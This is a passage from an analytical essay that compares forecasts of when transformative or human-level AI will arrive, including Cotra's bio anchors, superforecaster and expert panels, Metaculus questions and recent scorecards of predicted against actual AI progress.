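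The superforecasters made their forecasts two years after Cotra, for a date one year nearer, but were much less accurate on spending. Their estimate for the cost of the largest training run was about ten times too low, and the actual cost was far outside their range. Many of them had multiplied the current cost by a modest amount. Cotra had asked how much a company would pay if it thought transformative AI was within reach, which turned out to be a better approach.

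The tournament's forecasters predicted progress in algorithms better than Cotra did, though still not well. They only had to forecast progress for image classifiers, so they may have done better partly because their question was easier.

It is harder to say who was right about the price of compute. In 2022 Cotra raised her forecast for 2025 from 4e17 to 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar because better chips had come out, large companies got discounts, and utilization had improved. The superforecasters predicted 7e17 for 2024. Hadshar compared both forecasts with a 2023 estimate from Epoch AI and concluded that both were already inaccurate and that Cotra's would prove closer. However, at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, a dollar rents 7e17 FLOP, which matches the superforecasters' prediction. An owner who kept its chips busy for four years would get about 1.2e18 FLOP per dollar, a third of Cotra's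 revised forecast. Her original forecast was closer to the cost of a real training run than her revised one.

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a 20% chance that the training run is affordable by 2050, and a median date of about 2090. With their most aggressive inputs, the median is about 2065. Slow growth in spending is the largest cause of the delay.

The superforecasters didn't accept the model. With their inputs, it gives a 35% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2070, but when the organizers asked them directly, their median was 3.75%. That question defined transformative AI as a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak. When asked about AI that could cheaply replace human labour or change the world to a similar degree, they gave 13%, more than three times as high, although both answers could be read as forecasts of human-level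 AI.

### One number for each input

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, argued in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that Cotra's forecast put too little weight on early dates. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hobbhahn blames this partly on her use of single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress and the price of compute. She did use a very wide probability distribution for required compute.

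At Cotra's growth rates for spending and hardware, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude between available and required compute takes 31 years to close if algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, 16 years if they improve threefold, and 11 years if they improve sixfold. A forecaster who was unsure which rate was right should therefore have given a range of twenty years, even if they knew exactly how much compute was required. Cotra let readers change the inputs, but her headline probabilities did not include this uncertainty.

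Hobbhahn's criticism holds up well, although he had two more years of data when he made it. His own forecasts were also too cautious. In December 2023 he added a note that his median was now 2030 or earlier, sooner than the most aggressive forecast in his original post.

### What the record can't settle

Until people agree that human-level AI exists, we can check a forecast's inputs but not its date, so we can't yet tell whether Cotra's estimate of 2050 was wrong. Alexander calls it twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with what forecasters believe now. Those forecasters could all be wrong, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they read each other's work.

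The required compute is the most important input that we can't yet check. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating it was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. The first claim is fair, since Crox's change to the requirement moved Davidson's date by more years than his change to the growth rates did. But it's too early to say that Cotra was wrong, because nobody knows yet how much compute human-level AI takes.

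We can test the lowest estimates, though. If we adjust for better algorithms, the largest training run of 2025 used more than ten times the median compute estimate from Cotra's lifetime anchor, but it didn't produce transformative AI. This is good evidence against that anchor, which she gave only 5% of the weight.

Alexander says we can also rule out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and is moving on to tasks that take hours. But he confuses METR's horizon, which describes what a finished model can do, with Cotra's, which describes how the model is trained. If a model trained mostly on short problems can do a day's work, that supports the short-horizon anchor. The anchor's median of 1e31 FLOP is also still above the largest training run of 2025, so no run has tested it yet.

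### Cotra's later forecasts

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. She had come to think that AI able to automate most AI research would be transformative enough, because it could quickly develop the remaining capabilities. This is an easier target than automating science as a whole, so part of the change comes from the new definition.

In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that in the early 2030s AI would probably become better than any human expert at every task a person can do remotely from a computer. That date is earlier than her 2022 estimate, even though the standard is stricter.

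She has also made short-term predictions that we can check. According to her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she somewhat overestimated AI's benchmark scores for 2025 and greatly underestimated revenue. She expected the leading AI companies' annualized revenue to reach about $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion.

Her predictions for 2026 were too cautious about abilities as well. In January she predicted that the longest METR time horizon would be 24 hours by December. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) recounts that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and that she raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten other predictions as of August. AI had solved the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, as she expected, but was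 nowhere near organizing a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, she thought AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

Cotra doesn't think this means she should automatically bring her long-term dates forward. She chose tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks are also unusually easy for AI.

### Panels, crowds and a scorecard

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters instead of starting from compute. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, meaning AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

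Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, has two questions about general AI. To count as "weakly general", an AI has to pass a Turing test, do well on a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. The "first general AI system" has to pass a harder Turing test and also assemble a model car.

| Forecast | Target | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, spring 2026 | A company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
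| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Agreement that AGI exists | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Agreement that AGI exists | 2050 |

The panel's dates apply only if the agreement comes before 2100, and the experts' median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. Without that condition, their median date would be later than 2050.

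Different definitions explain some of this spread, since replacing programmers is a narrower goal than outperforming nearly every profession. They don't explain why the panel's dates are more than a decade later than Cotra's, because her 2026 target, AI better than any expert at remote work, is at least as demanding as the panel's. Requiring most of the panel to agree may add a few years, but the rest of the gap is a disagreement about the pace of progress.

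People who expected fast progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores forecasts covering about 18 months, including his own as a panel member. In 2025 he was more optimistic than most of the panel, predicting that AI would solve 32% of the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

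Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it got there in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by December, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Among the groups Todd compares, superforecasters underestimated progress the most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that advances they predicted six months ahead usually took six to eighteen months.

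Some forecasts were also too fast. In Crox's most aggressive scenario, AI would have largely solved FrontierMath's original problems by the end of 2025, about nine months too early.

Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI. A January 2026 review of forecasts for 2025, listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, found that they were mostly right about benchmarks and mixed on real-world effects. Many of Todd's examples come from mathematics and programming in 2026, when progress was unusually fast. A forecaster could have missed that speed-up and still be right about when AI will be able to do everything else.

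Todd and most of the panel also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there hasn't been one. This is more relevant to Cotra's 2050 date than a mathematics score is, because she was originally estimating when AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did.
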